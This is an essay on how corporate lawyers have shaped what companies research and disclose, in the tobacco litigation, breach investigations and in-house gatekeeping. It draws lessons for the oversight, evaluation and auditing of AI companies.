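Tobacco lawyers helped decide what their companies would find out, whereas GM's lawyers mostly failed to pass on what they knew. In August 2006, in a case brought by the US government, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that Philip Morris and other cigarette makers had broken federal racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for 50 years. She wrote that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" at every stage, as quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*.

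Kessler's *Final Opinion* describes how the general counsels of rival tobacco companies met as the Committee of Counsel, which coordinated legal strategy and had a say in research. The industry told the public that it paid for independent science through the Council for Tobacco Research, where a board of scientists chose which projects to support. But lawyers chose a separate set of studies, known as Special Projects, that they expected to produce helpful evidence or friendly expert witnesses. The public could therefore mistake these studies for work that scientists had chosen on its merits.

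Companies also stopped some of their own research. At Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, evidence that it is addictive. Lawyers examined his work because it might affect lawsuits. The company made him withdraw a paper in 1983 and closed his laboratory the following year.

Tobacco company lawyers also tried to keep existing research from being disclosed. In 1985 J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, proposed labelling some scientific documents "deadwood" and shipping them out of the country. Lawyers also had scientific reports sent to them so that the companies could claim privilege. In 1998 a Minnesota judge applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered the industry to hand over about 39,000 documents it had withheld. Judge Kessler required the companies to keep making internal documents public for another 15 years, according to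 Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006). No lawyer was a defendant, so she could criticise their conduct but not punish them for it.

Lawyers' control over which questions scientists may ask is the part of this history most relevant to AI. An AI company's lawyers could advise against studying whether its model deceives users, or fund an outside academic whose earlier work suggests it does not. Such advice might stay secret, since one judge in Meta's litigation held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research. If the companies fund research jointly, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, one useful test is whether scientists choose the projects and can publish results that the companies dislike.

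The motives of tobacco and AI companies are much less similar. Tobacco companies were trying to deny a danger their own scientists had largely accepted. The heads of leading AI companies publicly say their technology could be catastrophic, and there is no evidence that their lawyers have organised a campaign to hide this.

However, outsiders may find it harder to discover the truth about AI than about tobacco. Researchers linked smoking to cancer without seeing company documents because they could study millions of smokers. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but not one that a company uses only internally, such as the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

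### Data breaches and reports that nobody writes

After a cyberattack, a company usually hires specialists to find out how the attackers got in. In the United States a lawyer often runs this investigation, partly so that the company can claim privilege over the findings. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects security, based on 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

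The researchers did not record the interviews, because people were uncomfortable being recorded, but they took detailed notes and later sent participants a summary to check. They did not interview any company's general counsel. They acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is across the industry, though they spoke to lawyers at 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers.

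None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups". Several lawyers said they were least likely to want one when the victim's security had been very poor, so the companies with the most to learn were the least likely to have a written account.

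Lawyers became more cautious after a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report in 2020. Capital One already had a contract with the same investigators for similar work, and the judge concluded that it would have commissioned much the same report even if it had not expected a lawsuit. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of his cases had produced written reports before the ruling, and that at most 25% did afterwards.

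Recommendations worried lawyers even more. One lawyer said that if investigators offered nine ideas for fixing a client's security, he would tell them to leave all nine out of the report. If the client adopted only three and one of the other six would have prevented the next attack, the report would help whoever sued. This is sound legal advice, but it leaves the security staff without the list. Investigators said that the staff then struggled to get money from senior managers for fixes that no outside expert had recommended in writing.

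Many lawyers said they passed on recommendations orally, and some dismissed written ones as boilerplate meant to sell more services. Oral advice may be enough for a simple fix, but one investigator pointed out that nobody could read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person who heard the advice might leave. Others said lawyers made mistakes when they relayed technical advice.

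Investigators had little reason to resist because many depended on a few law firms for work. One said he was generally "a lot more afraid of the lawyers than the client". An AI company's outside evaluators would face similar pressure if the company's law firm chose them, set their questions and could give the next job to someone else.

Lawyers are still giving this kind of advice. In a 2025 article summarised in Dissent's *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025), lawyers at Greenberg Traurig told companies to assume that privilege will not cover communications with forensic investigators. They suggested giving important updates by phone instead of email where possible.

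METR's published report on the Hugging Face break-in has a similar gap. The agreed terms excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and that is the kind of finding breach lawyers try hardest to keep out of writing. It is not known whether a lawyer asked for that limit.

The study's findings apply less directly to pre-release tests. Courts have generally refused to protect routine security checks done before a breach, and most interviewees thought companies would keep doing them anyway because they were so useful. Lawyers did interfere with the wording of assessments. One told investigators to keep an alarming assessment in draft form, and another said that clients never received particularly negative ones. AI developers have less room to do this with their largest models because California requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, though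 a summary can still omit an alarming draft.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would cover a company's response to a breach whether or not it hired a lawyer. The company could share its findings with insurers and regulators without losing the privilege. In return, it would have to disclose specific evidence about the attack, so that victims could still sue. An AI version might let a developer share its frank internal analysis of an incident with evaluators while requiring it to publish the models' logs. The privilege would work badly without the disclosure rule, because the company could then legally hide its analysis without having to reveal anything in exchange.

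### When in-house lawyers restrain a company

Scholars often call lawyers gatekeepers, meaning that they can prevent misconduct by refusing cooperation that a company needs. This works best when a refusal has a practical effect. Many listed companies let executives trade the company's shares only at certain times. Executives who also need the general counsel's approval for each trade make substantially smaller profits, which suggests they are exploiting less inside information. The published safety procedures of OpenAI and Anthropic do not require a lawyer's approval for a release.

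Pay tied to the share price can undo some of the benefit of having a lawyer among a company's senior executives. *Executive Gatekeepers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2015) found that these lawyers help prevent securities fraud, but less so when they gain more from a rise in the share price. A lawyer who holds $2 million of shares, for example, gains $20,000 from a 1% rise. A one standard deviation increase in this incentive, roughly the difference between an average lawyer and a strongly motivated one, removed at least two thirds of the protection against fraud.

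AI companies also pay their lawyers partly in equity, so the finding is a reason to pay the lawyers who advise on safety more in salary and less in shares. But the finding concerns securities fraud, which is illegal, while releasing a risky model often breaks no law.

How lawyers see their job also matters. In *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs*, Nelson and Nielsen sorted in-house lawyers at large American companies into "cops" who police the business, "counsel" who mix legal and business advice, and "entrepreneurs" who look for ways to make law profitable. But they also found that in-house lawyers presented themselves as enthusiastic supporters of the company's goals. *The Tournament of Influence*, from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, reports that employers sometimes discourage lawyers from saying no, based on 67 interviews and a survey of 400 in-house lawyers in England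 and Wales. The AI companies' job advertisements emphasize enabling responsible work and mostly describe the counsel role. A lawyer in that role may hear about a risky plan early, because colleagues do not avoid meeting with them, but may also find it harder to object.

In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress tried to strengthen lawyers' role as gatekeepers by requiring them to report evidence of securities violations up the chain of command. *Who Let the Lawyers Out*, an article on the role of chief legal officers, argues that such rules are not enough and lists later scandals, including GM's. That list can't show how many scandals the rule prevented. But GM's case shows one of the rule's limits, because a lawyer who thinks of an injury claim as a question of cost may not see any violation to report.

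The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a subtler failure, in which lawyers get the company to act but the action achieves little. *Working Law* (2016) examines American laws that ban discrimination at work in general terms without telling employers what to do. Employers responded, often on the advice of lawyers and personnel managers, by writing policies and setting up complaint procedures. Judges then began to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped define what the law required of them. Many women who used the procedures to report harassment found them a waste of time.

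In *Let's Talk*, Krawiec (2019) identifies three conditions that encourage this kind of compliance on paper: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and legal professionals who interpret the rules for everyone else. All three apply to AI. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, nobody can count the disasters a safety framework has prevented, and lawyers will advise on what is enough to comply. A court might eventually accept a well-written framework and an anonymous hotline as proof of care, even if engineers ignored the framework and were afraid to use the hotline.

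AI safety is easier to check than fairness at work, however, because outsiders can repeat some of the tests. If an employer says its complaint procedure is effective, an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. If an AI company reports that its safeguards stopped 98 of 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, an auditor with access to the model can make 100 attempts of their own. Illinois's auditors would repeat the judges' mistake if they only confirmed that the framework exists and that staff signed the right forms.
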